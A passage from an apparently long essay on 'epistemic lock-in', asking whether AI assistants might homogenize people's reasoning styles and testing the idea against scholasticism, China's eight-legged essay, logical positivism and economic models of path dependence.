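In the model, personalized AIs preserve more variety among writers. If half of what each AI learns comes from its own user and half from everyone, writers with a conformity of 0.6 keep 57 percent of their differences instead of 40 percent. In a simulation with 100 writers, the measure of diversity was three times as high with full personalization as with none. A personalized assistant could still lock Marta into her own habits.

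### From a number to a style

Thejaswi and colleagues exclude reasoning from their analysis, and Qiu and colleagues' equations cover only one belief. A mathematical model of an epistemic style would have to include changes in people's standards of evidence.

A simple version would let the weights that people give to different kinds of evidence change in each round. Users would learn weights from the assistant as well as conclusions, and the assistant would learn them from its users:

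new weight = old weight + a × (assistant's weight − old weight) + correction from results.

The number a measures how readily the user adopts the assistant's standards. The last term is the change she makes when she sees how her decisions turn out. A second equation would describe how the assistant's weights change in response to its users' weights.

The evidence people receive would also have to depend on their style. In Qiu and colleagues' equations, a new case arrives in every round whatever people believe, so anyone can always find the truth by looking at her private average. But if Marta learns to give personal stories no weight, she will stop asking her neighbours for them and won't hear the ones that might have changed her mind. A style could then last even if the echo was weak, because people would no longer receive the evidence against it.

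People could also learn from the assistant when to stop looking for evidence. Someone who stops after one balanced answer gathers less evidence of her own in each round, so the assistant's answer has more influence on what she believes, even if she trusts it no more than before.

The outcome would depend in large part on how much people correct their methods after seeing the results. Where they can see how well a method works, as in chess or the network game, this correction could outweigh the assistant's influence. For decisions like Marta's, it would be small and based mostly on guesswork.

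## Scholasticism in the universities

Ways of reasoning have dominated for centuries without any feedback loop between people and machines. From the thirteenth century to the seventeenth, most European universities taught scholasticism, a method of settling questions by arguing for and against an answer, largely from authoritative texts. Scholastics mostly used it to teach Aristotle's philosophy. Critics complained that scholastics could no longer think in any other way, which makes them a natural test case for epistemic lock-in. The method and the doctrine need to be considered separately, because either could outlast the other.

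### One question from Aquinas

Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar who taught at Paris, wrote his *Summa Theologiae* in the 1260s and 1270s. It consists of short articles, nearly all with the same parts. In one article of *The Work of the Second Day*, question 68 of the first part, Aquinas asks whether there are waters above the firmament, which God makes on the second day of creation.

The article opens with three objections, which are arguments against the answer Aquinas will give. The first is that water is heavy, so its place is below. The second is that the firmament is round, and experience shows that a fluid won't stay still on a round surface. The third is that water exists to combine with other elements, which happens only on earth, so water above the firmament would be useless, and God makes nothing useless.

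Aquinas then cites a contrary authority, the verse of Genesis in which God divides the waters above the firmament from those below it.

Aquinas begins his own answer with Augustine's remark that Scripture has more authority than any human genius. The waters must therefore exist, and only their nature is open to discussion. Origen had taken them for spiritual beings, because the psalmist calls on them to praise God. Aquinas prefers the view of Basil, who pointed out that fire and hail are also called on to praise God. So the waters are physical, but what they are depends on what "firmament" means. Aquinas sets out several possibilities without choosing between them.

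In the replies he returns to the objections and answers them under each of the main readings:

| If the firmament is | The waters are | They stay up because | Their use is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A starry heaven made of earthly elements | Ordinary water | Thinner water belongs around the heavens | To cool the heavenly bodies |
| A starry heaven made of something else | A transparent heaven, watery only in appearance | They aren't really water | To turn the heavens each day |
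| The part of the air where clouds gather | Vapour | Vapour rises | To make rain |

The objection about round surfaces applies only to ordinary water, and Aquinas borrows two replies to it from Basil. Something round underneath may not be round on top, or the waters may be frozen solid. Following Augustine, he refuses to say that God holds the waters up by a miracle, because the question is how God made the natures of things.

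### What the form rewards

Arguing like this makes a person very good at drawing distinctions. Once "firmament" and "water" have several senses, Genesis no longer conflicts with physics. In another article of the same question, Aquinas considers whether there is one heaven or many. Chrysostom had said one and Basil many, but Aquinas calls their disagreement "more verbal than substantive", since Chrysostom was counting the whole and Basil its parts.

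The form also rewards consistency. A reader who accepts Aristotle's view that the heavens contain no earthly elements can't also put ordinary water there. The form is stricter than Marta's lists of pros and cons in one respect, because Aquinas has to answer every objection, while she can leave a con unanswered if the pros outweigh it.

Observation plays only a small part. Aquinas mentions that vapour doesn't appear to rise even as high as some mountain peaks, which counts against putting it beyond the stars. But such an observation can only rule out a reading of the verse, not the verse itself. In an earlier article he adopts Augustine's policy of holding to the truth of Scripture without clinging to one interpretation so firmly that believers would look ridiculous if a good argument later refuted it. The policy is sensible for a reader, but it makes the conclusion almost impossible to refute.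 Aquinas also doesn't say which reading is most probable or how anyone could find out. Inquiry stops when every objection has a reply, much as it does with Marta's lists.

An article about a biblical verse was bound to rely on authority. Brandt (2014), in *Negotiating Authority and Epistemic Humility*, interprets this part of the *Summa* as training in how to read the Church Fathers with reverence. Scholastics who wrote about motion or logic had more freedom to argue, and some of them argued against Aristotle.

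### How universities passed it on

The masters at Paris made Aristotle compulsory only forty years after a papal legate had banned much of his work. *Statutes for the University of Paris, 1215*, issued by the legate Robert de Courçon, required lectures on Aristotle's logic but forbade any on his natural philosophy and metaphysics. In *Parens Scientiarum* (1231), Pope Gregory IX barred lectures on the forbidden books on nature until they had been examined. By 1255 the masters of arts had put the *Physics* and the *Metaphysics* on a timetable. Their *Statute of the Faculty of Arts of the University of Paris* gave a master who lectured on nothing else six weeks for the first four books of the *Ethics* and one week for a short work on death and life. Anyone who broke the rules risked suspension for up to a year. Claude Lafleur concludes from the official statutes that the arts faculty had become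 an "Aristotle's Faculty".

Statutes are better evidence of what the authorities wanted than of what happened in class. The masters wrote this one because some of them were rushing through the books.

All the teachers had trained in the same system. De Courçon's rules required a student to attend arts lectures for at least six years before giving any, and then to promise to teach for at least two years. *Errors Condemned at Paris, 1241* includes the end of a statute of 1272, which all the masters of arts swore to obey and which also required every future head of the faculty to make new teachers swear the same oath.

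The basic theology textbook was Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, a twelfth-century collection of what the authorities had said on each question. According to the Medieval Sourcebook's *Courses in Theology and Medicine*, lecturers taught it in the regular courses and left the Bible to the extraordinary ones. Aspiring masters of theology had to lecture on the *Sentences*, and many of the resulting commentaries survive. Commentators started from Lombard's questions even when they disagreed with his answers.

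Students had to take part in disputations to earn a degree. In a disputation, a respondent defended a thesis against opponents, and a master usually gave the final resolution. At fifteenth-century Leipzig, a candidate for the bachelor's degree had to respond twelve times. A candidate for the master's degree had to declare that he had attended thirty bachelors' disputations and had argued in each one if he got the chance.

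The most detailed rules came from the Jesuits, a Catholic order that ran a large network of colleges. Six men drafted a trial version of the order's *Ratio Studiorum*, or plan of studies, in 1586. Committees in every province reviewed it, and the head of the order issued the final version in 1599.

Under this plan, a professor of philosophy had to follow Aristotle on anything important, unless Aristotle contradicted the faith or the common teaching of the schools. He could not introduce new ways of teaching or of running disputations. His students were to learn from the start that it was shameful to depart from the scholastic form. In a disputation, an opponent might argue that water would fall from the heavens, because water is heavy and heavy things fall. The defender first had to repeat the whole argument. He then conceded or denied each premise in turn, or occasionally drew a distinction,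 such as one between ordinary water and a transparent heaven that people call water. He rarely gave reasons unless asked.

Under the same plan, professors had to keep pressing a good objection as long as it had any force. They were not to use the scholastic method on questions peculiar to Scripture, and their pupils read Cicero and Euclid. So even the Jesuits, who put their loyalty to Aristotle in writing more explicitly than almost anyone, didn't teach only one way of thinking.

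### Was it locked in?

Scholasticism clearly passes the test of dominance. Aristotle was at the centre of the arts course at Paris in 1255 and of Jesuit philosophy in 1599, and many universities kept him there until well after 1650. But this four-century run is weaker evidence of lock-in than it seems, because for most of that time critics had objections to Aristotle but no other system that covered motion, the heavens, animals and the soul, so a university that dropped him would have had little to teach in his place.

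By the 1640s scholasticism had a rival in the new philosophy of René Descartes, and the dispute over it at Utrecht is the best evidence for lock-in. Henricus Regius, the professor of medicine, taught it and had students defend it in disputations. Gisbertus Voetius, a theologian who was then rector, led the opposition, and in March 1642 the university's senate condemned the new philosophy. Descartes printed the judgment that year in a letter to the Jesuit Jacques Dinet. The professors objected that the new philosophy conflicted with theology and undermined what universities everywhere taught. They also complained that students who took it up would no longer understand the technical terms in traditional books, lectures and debates.

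That last complaint nearly meets the third test for lock-in, because it amounts to keeping the old philosophy because everyone else already uses it. The complaint was also true, and a student who hoped for a career had reason to care. But much of Descartes's physics turned out to be wrong, so it's doubtful that the senate was resisting a good reason to change. The resistance didn't last long either, since Cartesians were teaching at both Utrecht and Leiden within about twenty years.

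Much earlier, Bishop Stephen Tempier had attacked Aristotelian teaching at Paris itself. On 7 March 1277 he forbade 219 theses under discussion in the arts faculty. Anyone who taught them or listened to them faced excommunication unless he turned himself in within seven days. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277* explains, historians still disagree about Tempier's motives and targets. Roland Hissette could match only 79 of the theses to known works from the arts faculty, with varying confidence. Some may have come from Greek or Arabic books, from theologians such as Aquinas, or from students arguing in class.

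The French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem thought that the condemnation marked the birth of modern science. One of the forbidden theses was that God could not move the heavens in a straight line, because this would leave a vacuum. Once scholars had to admit that God could do this, they were free to reason about a vacuum, which Aristotle had thought impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no historian of medieval science now accepts Duhem's claim. The historian Edward Grant probably comes closest, and his chapter *The effect of the condemnation of 1277* emphasizes natural philosophy and the idea of God's absolute power. The condemnation certainly had some effect. Peter of Auvergne, a Paris master, wrote two sets of questions on Aristotle's *On the Heavens* and changed his mind in the later one about whether the world is eternal.

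Tempier's condemnation shows that Aristotle's doctrines were already open to challenge 22 years after the faculty had made his books compulsory, but it is poor evidence of open-mindedness. He banned particular conclusions but not the method of objections and replies, which scholars went on using to discuss the vacuum. University and church authorities issued about sixteen lists of condemned articles at Paris in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and bachelors of theology had to swear not to uphold such articles.

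Jean Buridan, who taught arts at Paris in the fourteenth century, is a better example of criticism from within. Aristotle held that a moving body needs something to keep it moving, so a thrown stone must get its push from the surrounding air. Buridan pointed out that a smith's wheel keeps spinning without leaving its place, so no air can be pushing it from behind, and that a lance pointed at both ends flies as well as one with a blunt back. He proposed that the thrower gives the stone an impetus, which lasts until air resistance and the stone's weight wear it down. The impetus is greater the faster the stone moves and the more matter it contains.

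He made this argument in a set of questions on Aristotle's *Physics*, using the standard form, in which an author had to state the case against a position. But impetus is less of a break with Aristotle than Duhem believed, since it keeps the principle that motion needs a mover and puts the mover inside the stone.

At about the same time, a group of scholars at Merton College, now known as the Oxford Calculators, worked out how far a body travels if its speed increases evenly:

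distance = (starting speed + final speed) / 2 × time.

A body that accelerates steadily from rest to 10 metres a second in 4 seconds covers 5 × 4 = 20 metres. The rule is correct, and nothing like it appears in Aristotle. But the Calculators applied it to imaginary bodies, often as an exercise in logic, and measured nothing. About two hundred years later, the Spanish Dominican Domingo de Soto became the first scholar known to have connected this kind of motion with falling bodies. Galileo then tested the connection by timing balls rolling down a slope. Good clocks would have helped, but the long delay is what one would expect if scholars who reasoned in this style were rewarded for solving a problem on paper and had no reason to go further.

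Charles Schmitt argued in *Aristotle and the Renaissance* (1983) that historians should speak of Aristotelianisms in the plural, because Renaissance Aristotelians disagreed with one another and borrowed freely from Plato's followers and from the new science. This variety rules out a lock-in so complete that nobody could think of an alternative. It may also have helped the framework survive. Grant suggested in *Aristotelianism and the Longevity of the Medieval World View* (1978) that the question form let scholars depart from Aristotle on one point without asking how this affected the rest of his system. They could then make many corrections without seeing a reason to replace it.

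The doctrine was probably locked in to some extent, but only inside universities and only during the last few decades of its dominance, when there was strong evidence against it. Whether the method was locked in is harder to judge. The variety of the scholastics' answers isn't evidence against lock-in, since they gave all of them in the same form. But they had no results that would have shown the form was failing, at least until other people began to produce them.

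### How the dominance ended

The early critics were humanists, who wanted students to read the classics and live well, and they cared more about the purpose of learning than about physics. Kittelson and Transue (1984), in *Rebirth, Reform, and Resilience*, quote a letter of about 1335 in which the poet Petrarch mocks an elderly dialectician for never moving on from arguing. Elsewhere Petrarch asks what use it is to know the nature of beasts, birds and fishes while neglecting the nature of man. Lorenzo Valla, a fifteenth-century scholar of Latin, wrote that theologians relied on philosophy to weed out heresy when it was really a seedbed of heresy. Many humanists taught outside the universities, for example as royal lecturers in Paris, and Kittelson and Transue note that natural scientists later did much the same.

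Printing made it easier to spread and find ideas outside the universities. Readers could buy Plato, Lucretius and Archimedes, and Martin Luther made his case against the theologians to the general public in German. But printers also sold many copies of Aristotle and of textbooks about him, so printing alone didn't determine whether scholasticism would keep its hold.

Courts offered another way out of the universities. In 1610 Galileo left his post at the University of Padua to become mathematician and philosopher to the Grand Duke of Tuscany, with no duty to teach. He had just seen mountains on the moon through his telescope, but Aristotle's followers believed that heavenly bodies were perfect spheres. One of them, Lodovico delle Colombe, replied that clear crystal might fill the valleys and leave the surface smooth. This was the same kind of argument as Basil's frozen waters, and no telescope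 of the time could refute it. Yet Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed Galileo's main observations in 1611, so their scholastic training didn't stop them from accepting what they saw.

By the 1660s, London and Paris had scientific societies, where a person could win a reputation by reporting an experiment instead of defending a thesis. Members argued about results from barometers and air pumps. The new mathematics also gave exact predictions, which anyone with good instruments could check. Like the players in the network game, natural philosophers now had something like a score. Isaac Newton's student notebook from Cambridge shows the change. It contains notes on Aristotle from the official course and then, from about 1664, questions he set himself after reading Descartes and other recent authors.

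### Disputation without Aristotle

Universities gave up Aristotle's physics long before they gave up disputation. In the eighteenth century, Cambridge students still had to dispute in Latin, using syllogisms, but they often defended propositions from Newton. Cambridge kept these disputations into the nineteenth century. In Sweden and Norway, doctoral candidates still defend their theses in public against an appointed opponent.

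A student who defended Newton had to put his case in the old form, but everyone present knew that it rested on calculation and observation. The form of the disputation outlasted the standard of evidence behind it, so this should not be counted as the survival of scholastic reasoning. Conversely, people could stop holding disputations and still feel that a question is closed once each objection has a reply.

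### The eight-legged essay

The civil service examinations of imperial China are a good test of whether examinations hold a style in place, because they had far more power over careers than a European degree did. From the late fifteenth century, candidates wrote what came to be called eight-legged essays. The examiner set a quotation from the Confucian classics, and the candidate explained it in a fixed sequence that included pairs of passages, or "legs", with matching length and grammar. He was expected to follow the interpretation of Zhu Xi, a philosopher who had died in 1200. Benjamin Elman describes the system in *A Cultural History of Civil Examinations in Late Imperial China* (2000).

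The essay form depended heavily on the examinations. The government dropped the essay from them in the 1660s but restored it within a few years. It abandoned the essay again at the start of the twentieth century and abolished the examinations in 1905. Few people kept writing these essays once there was nothing to gain from them. The end of the examinations wasn't the only cause, since those years also brought new schools, foreign pressure and the fall of the dynasty, but it's hard to see what besides the examinations could have kept the essay in use.

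Elman has also written about the evidential scholars of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, many of whom had trained for the examinations and some of whom had passed them. They had learned to produce the official form on demand, but their own research followed different standards. They checked the classics against inscriptions, old pronunciations and early quotations. One of them, Yan Ruoqu, argued that several chapters of the *Documents*, a classic that candidates had to study, were later forgeries. Examiners eventually began to ask about this research.

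The examinations therefore seem to have preserved a way of writing much better than a way of judging evidence. However, the evidential scholars were a small elite with libraries and learned friends, and an ordinary candidate may never have met any standard but the examiners'. If hospitals and employers demanded lists of pros and cons, Marta would no doubt supply them, but she could still decide in her own way at home. The Chinese examiners had no influence over what a scholar did in his study after he finished his essay, whereas Marta can use her assistant at home too.

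## Logical positivism and its collapse

Scholastics left their standard of evidence largely unstated, so critics had to attack it one conclusion at a time. The logical positivists, who began meeting in Vienna in the 1920s, tried to state theirs exactly. According to their verification principle, a claim about the world is meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against it. By 1970, few philosophers still defended it. This quick collapse could mean positivism was never locked in, or that a style of reasoning is easier to remove once someone has written it down.

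### Asking what would settle it

Positivists recognised only two kinds of meaningful statement. Analytic statements, such as "no bachelor is married" and the truths of mathematics, are true because of what their words or symbols mean. Every other meaningful statement is empirical and must be testable by observation.

The observation only has to be possible in principle. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer gives the example of mountains on the far side of the moon, in a passage reproduced in University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011). Nobody could go and look in 1936, but people knew what seeing the mountains would be like, so the claim that they existed was meaningful. By contrast, he could conceive of no observation that would bear on the claim that the Absolute, which some philosophers took to be ultimate reality, enters into evolution but can't itself evolve.

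Philosophers could now treat any question the same way, by asking what observation would settle it. If they could describe one, the question belonged to science. If the question was really about the meanings of words, they could answer it by analysis, and otherwise they dismissed it.

Suppose Marta asks whether she ought to keep her promise to her father. Whether he would be lonely in a care home is an empirical question. But even if she knew every such fact, no further observation could tell her what she ought to do. *Ayer, Alfred Jules (1910–1989)* explains that, on Ayer's view, a statement of value expresses an emotion, with overtones of a command, and isn't a genuine statement. Someone who reasons like this has most of an epistemic style, because she has a rule for which questions to pursue, what counts as evidence and when to stop.

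### From Vienna to Britain and America

The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who met around the philosopher Moritz Schlick from 1924 to 1936. Its leaders included the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the social scientist Otto Neurath. Many of them had political hopes for their philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism*, they believed that metaphysical habits of thought supported the racial hatreds of the day and traditional ideas about gender roles. The Circle published a manifesto in 1929, took over a journal the next year, and held international congresses throughout the 1930s. According to *Verifiability Principle*, Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Circle, was the first to state the principle explicitly, in 1930.

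Ayer attended the Circle's meetings in the winter of 1932–33, when he was 22. His *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) attracted wide discussion at once and sold extremely well after the war. Bertrand Russell wrote in his *Review of Language, Truth and Logic* (1947) that he would have liked to write the book himself when he was young.

Meanwhile the Circle was breaking up. Neurath fled Austria in 1934, and a deranged student murdered Schlick on the steps of the university in 1936. Carnap reached Chicago that year. Hans Reichenbach, who led an allied group in Berlin, had to leave Germany in 1933 and reached Los Angeles in 1938 after five years in Turkey. The movement owed much of its American success to this forced emigration. The exiles and their American allies eventually held posts at most major American universities and helped run two new journals. Reichenbach taught so many influential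 students that nearly every philosopher of science in the United States can trace a line of teachers back to him.

### The search for an exact test

To use the principle against metaphysics, positivists needed a test that would exclude the Absolute without excluding science. They first tried tests that required proof, but each one rejected sentences that everybody understands:

| A sentence has meaning only if observations could | An ordinary sentence that fails | Why it fails |
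|---|---|---|
| Prove it | All swans are white | There may always be another swan |
| Disprove it | There is a red swan | It may be somewhere nobody has looked |
| Do one or the other | Every lock has a key | Proof needs every lock, and disproof needs a search of every key |

Claims about electrons also fail all three, because no list of observations logically implies that electrons exist or that they don't.

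Ayer therefore proposed a weaker test in 1936. A statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply alone. But he didn't restrict the premises, and Isaiah Berlin pointed out that every statement then passes. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is red" together imply "This is red", which the premise doesn't imply alone. So the sentence about the Absolute passes, as does any other sentence when paired with a premise of the same form.

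In his second edition of 1946, Ayer restricted the premises in a way that excluded Berlin's. A statement is directly verifiable if it reports an observation, or if it can be added to observation reports to imply an observation that those reports don't imply alone. It is indirectly verifiable if it does the same when added to premises that are each analytic, directly verifiable or already shown to be indirectly verifiable.

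Three years later, in a two-page review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949), the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new test was hardly better than the old one. His proof needs three observation reports, none of which implies another:

- p: the kettle is hot
- q: the lamp is lit
- r: the cat is asleep

Let s be the sentence under test, "The Absolute is lazy." Now combine all four into one sentence, M:

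(not p and q) or (r and not s).

In words, either the kettle isn't hot and the lamp is lit, or the cat is asleep and the Absolute isn't lazy.

If the kettle is hot, the first half of M is false. So if M is also true, its second half must be true, which means the cat is asleep. The kettle being hot doesn't by itself imply that the cat is asleep, so M is directly verifiable and Ayer has to allow it as a premise.

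If the Absolute is lazy, the second half of M is false, so the first half must be true and the lamp is lit. Thus s and M together imply an observation. Unless M alone implies that observation, s is indirectly verifiable and so passes.

The only exception is if M alone implies that the lamp is lit. Then each half of M must imply it, including "the cat is asleep and the Absolute isn't lazy." "The cat is asleep" doesn't imply that the lamp is lit, so the implication must depend on "the Absolute isn't lazy," which makes that statement directly verifiable.

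The argument works for any sentence s, so either s or its denial passes the test. Since adding "not" can't turn nonsense into sense, the test doesn't rule out any sentence as meaningless.

### Hempel and Quine

Carl Hempel, a former student of Reichenbach's, reviewed the attempted repairs in *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950). One of his own objections was that a sentence such as "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes Ayer's test because it implies "This is red." But if the whole sentence is true or false, it is hard to deny that "the Absolute is lazy" is too. Hempel concluded that philosophers should stop looking for a test based on which observation sentences a statement implies.

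Hempel still had hopes for a different approach, in which a sentence is meaningful if it translates into a language built from logic and words for observable things. But this language had to include abstract scientific terms, which observations define only in part. Once it did, the test would accept a scientific theory with metaphysical sentences added to it. About a year after the first survey, Hempel gave up on this approach too. He concluded that only whole theories have empirical meaning, and that they have it to different degrees.

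In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who had visited the Circle as a young man, attacked the division between analytic and empirical statements. "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", but the replacement is legitimate only if the two expressions mean the same thing. Quine argued that attempts to explain sameness of meaning either rely on the idea of analytic truth, which makes them circular, or rely on other ideas that are no clearer.

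Quine also attacked the idea that each empirical statement has its own observations to confirm or refute it. Suppose Marta's thermometer reads 96 degrees in boiling water. She could give up her belief that water boils at 100 degrees, but she could also decide that the thermometer is faulty or that she is higher above sea level than she thought. The reading counts against her beliefs taken together, and she has to choose which to change. Quine thought that she could in principle keep any belief by changing enough of the others, and that no belief is safe from revision, even one about logic.

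Carnap had answers to much of this. He was designing languages for science, and in a designed language he could list the rules that fix what words mean. Analytic statements are those that follow from the rules. He thought even these statements could be revised, since people can always change the rules. Quine replied that writing "meaning postulates" at the top of a list doesn't explain what a meaning postulate is. Philosophers still disagree about the matter, but Quine offered an attractive picture of knowledge that didn't need the division between analytic and synthetic statements.

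### Why exactness made the principle vulnerable

Critics often say that the verification principle refutes itself. It doesn't seem to be true by definition, and no observation would confirm it, so by its own standard it is meaningless. Carnap replied that the principle is a proposal about how to speak. He recommended that scientists adopt a language in which every factual claim is open to test, because otherwise they would face "wearisome controversies" with no hope of ending them. This avoids the contradiction, but metaphysicians could decline the proposal, which made it a weaker challenge than Ayer's claim that they were talking nonsense.

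Church's proof was harder to answer because it used only Ayer's definitions and a logic that Ayer accepted. Positivists had demanded that philosophers make their claims precise enough to check, so they couldn't complain that Church had taken one of theirs too literally. They also took counterexamples seriously, as Ayer had shown by rewriting his test after Berlin's objection.

Nobody could do the same to Marta's lists of pros and cons, because she has never stated a rule for when a list settles a question, and without a rule a critic has nothing to derive an absurd conclusion from. If a particular list leads her astray, she can say that she left something out. A way of reasoning that people pick up from examples, as they would from an assistant, may therefore last longer than one they learn as a principle, even if it is no better.

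### What survived

In 1967 the philosopher John Passmore called logical positivism "dead, or as dead as a philosophical movement ever becomes", but added that the spirit of the Vienna Circle persisted. A popular version of this idea is that the movement's style outlasted its doctrine.

That is only partly right. Philosophers still value precise statements and clever counterexamples, but Russell and others had taught them to do so before the Circle met. The positivists were distinctive in their readiness to dismiss questions that no observation could settle, and this habit largely disappeared. Metaphysics grew steadily in the thirty years after Passmore wrote. Many of the new metaphysicians respected logic and science, though, so they differed somewhat from those Carnap had opposed.

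Psychology seems to be a better example, because its students still learn to give operational definitions. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman's *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that physicists spoke of distant events as simultaneous without saying how anyone could check. To prevent such mistakes, Bridgman proposed that the meaning of a concept is the set of operations people use to apply it. By this definition, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are strictly two different concepts.

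The psychologist S. S. Stevens brought this approach to his own field in the 1930s. He wanted researchers to define sensations by what people can discriminate, such as which of two tones they call louder. Similarly, someone studying rats might define hunger as hours since the last meal. But a colleague who defined it by how much the rat eats would be studying something else, and neither could ask which was the better measure of hunger. Psychologists eventually abandoned the strict doctrine so that they could ask such questions. In a methods course today, an operational definition is usually just a description of how the researcher measured something.

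So a useful habit did outlive a doctrine, but the doctrine was Bridgman's rather than the positivists'. His book appeared three years before Waismann's statement of the verification principle. The two ideas also differ, because Bridgman meant procedures that people carry out, while the positivists required only that an observation be possible in principle. They are still closely related. Hempel wrote in *Empiricist Criteria of Cognitive Significance*, reprinted in 1976, that operationists shared the demand for testability and that, in a sense, pragmatists did too.

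Many histories also describe an alliance between positivism and behaviourism, the school that limited psychology to observable behaviour. Laurence Smith disputes this in *Behaviorism and Logical Positivism* (1986). He argues that three leading behaviourists, Edward Tolman, Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, formed their views of science largely independently, before they had much contact with the positivists. Skinner, for example, drew on the physicist Ernst Mach, whom the Vienna Circle also admired. The behaviourists treated knowledge as something for psychologists to explain, while positivists such as Carnap wanted to analyse it with logic. If Smith is right, psychologists and philosophers came to sound alike partly because they had read the same earlier authors, which suggests that homogenization from a common source can look like one group influencing another.

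### Argument, generations and the Cold War

The critics' arguments do not seem to fully explain the decline. Church and Hempel defeated the versions of the verification principle they examined, but in 1956 Carnap published a new criterion that avoided the flaw in Ayer's tests by applying to individual terms instead of whole sentences. David Kaplan devised apparent counterexamples, and in 1976 Richard Creath showed that Carnap's criterion either escaped them or needed only a natural repair. Hardly anyone returned to the principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), Thomas Uebel suggests that philosophers had by then grown dissatisfied with Carnap's whole approach, which seemed too formal and too modest in its aims.

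Hempel's later career also suggests that argument alone doesn't explain positivism's decline. In the 1960s he publicly abandoned the positivists' standard account of scientific theories. According to *On Hempel on Hempel* (Lutz 2024), his replacement was identical to it on several central points, and some of his criticisms misdescribed his own earlier work. People may have been more eager to leave positivism behind than to change their views.

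Generational change can explain some of this. Reichenbach died in 1953 and Carnap in 1970, and ambitious younger philosophers had more to gain from opposing them than from repairing their definitions. But the decisive criticisms came earlier, from people in their forties who had worked alongside the positivists or shared their methods. Hempel had helped to build the programme he was criticising.

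George Reisch offers a political explanation in *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science* (2005). He argues that the movement arrived in America with plans for public education and social reform, championed by Neurath and the physicist Philipp Frank, and that anticommunist pressure made those plans dangerous to pursue. The FBI investigated both Frank and Carnap. By the end of the 1950s, only a technical subject with little relevance to the public remained.

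Reisch's thesis explains the movement's narrowing better than its end. Britain had no anti-communist campaign on the scale of McCarthyism, yet philosophers there lost interest in strict positivism even sooner. In his introduction to *Logical Positivism* (1959), Ayer describes how they had turned since the war to the close study of ordinary language. The movement had also lost its chief organiser when Neurath died in 1945, before the worst of the pressure began. Specialists also do well in formal logic in any political climate.

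Historians have since recovered many of the views lost in the narrowing. Michael Friedman, in *Reconsidering Logical Positivism* (1999), presents the early Carnap as asking how people with different private experiences can share objective knowledge, a question inherited from Kant. The textbook positivist, by contrast, wants to reduce all knowledge to reports of private sensations. Uebel finds disagreement throughout the Circle. Schlick thought that laws of nature were rules for making predictions and so did not have to pass the strict test. Carnap and Neurath had rejected that test by about 1931. Neurath preferred to ask whether a statement had any connection with others that people accept on evidence, and he offered no exact criterion that a logician could refute.

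English readers knew little of this because so many of them relied on Ayer's book, which gave them one clear and confident summary in place of the Vienna Circle's conflicting views. Carnap was living in Prague when Ayer visited Vienna. According to Uebel, the "classical position" that Ayer popularised is at best a partial account of where some members had started.

### Lock-in or fashion?

Positivism was dominant only in some places. Most philosophers in Europe and America probably never accepted it. Ayer claimed in 1959 that it was dominant in England and Scandinavia, but only if "positivism" covered every kind of analytical philosophy, including work by people who disliked the label. The strongest case for its dominance is in American philosophy of science in the 1940s and 1950s.

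Logical positivism persisted for a while after good objections appeared. The movement ended about twenty years after Church's review, but philosophers spent some of that time on repairs that might have worked. Hempel went from guarded hope to giving up in only about a year.

The test of cause counts most strongly against lock-in. Dominance can keep a style of thinking in place only by weakening the means of changing it, and the positivists kept those means intact. They trained people to find counterexamples and appointed them to good jobs. In 1962, their own *International Encyclopedia of Unified Science* published Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which many readers took as the strongest attack on the positivist picture of science. Carnap, one of the encyclopedia's editors, gladly accepted it.

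In philosophy as a whole, positivism was closer to a fashion than to lock-in, though it had serious arguments behind it. That conclusion is most doubtful for political philosophy, which the historian Peter Laslett declared dead for the moment in 1956, putting much of the blame on the positivists and their allies. Contrary evidence can expose a false answer, but when a profession dismisses a question, its members stop producing the work that might show the question was worth asking, and students have no good examples to learn from. If this had lasted, it would have met the third test. It didn't last, because some philosophers kept writing about justice, and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* made the subject central again in 1971.

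## Why a dominant method persists and what can dislodge it

Most philosophers dropped logical positivism within about twenty years of the best objections to it, but many universities kept teaching Aristotle's physics for decades after a rival appeared. Economists have a theory of why some choices outlast the reasons for them. They developed it for technologies such as keyboards and railways, but much of it also applies to methods of reasoning.

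### How an early lead can become permanent

The significance test has increasing returns, which means it becomes more attractive as more people use it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as demand grows, because engineers dam the best sites first. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Nobody can predict which side will win, and it may not be the better one. Once everyone drives on the same side, a small reward for using the other wouldn't make them switch.

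His later article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), made the idea famous. In its basic model, people choose in turn between two technologies. Suppose instead that families choose whether to make decisions by listing considerations or by talking over similar cases. Half initially value lists at 10 points and cases at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Each method gains a tenth of a point for every earlier user, because more people can help with it.

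While the two methods have similar numbers of users, each family chooses the one it prefers. But once 80 families have used lists and only 55 have used cases, even a family that prefers cases gets 8 + 8 = 16 points from lists and 10 + 5.5 = 15.5 from cases. From then on, every family chooses lists. Any lead of more than 20 families has this effect, and because families arrive in a random order, one method will eventually get that far ahead. This is called path dependence, which means that the outcome depends on the order of early events, some of them accidental.

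Neither method is better for everyone in that example. Arthur also described a case in which one of them is. The numbers come from an encyclopedia article by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, *Path Dependence*, and they are now the same for all users:

| Earlier users of the method | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of method A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of method B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

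Suppose each person sensibly picks whichever method is worth more at the time. The first person picks method A because it is worth 10 and method B is worth only 4. Her choice makes A slightly better and leaves B at 4, so everyone after her picks A too. After 90 choices A is worth 19, but B could have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead.

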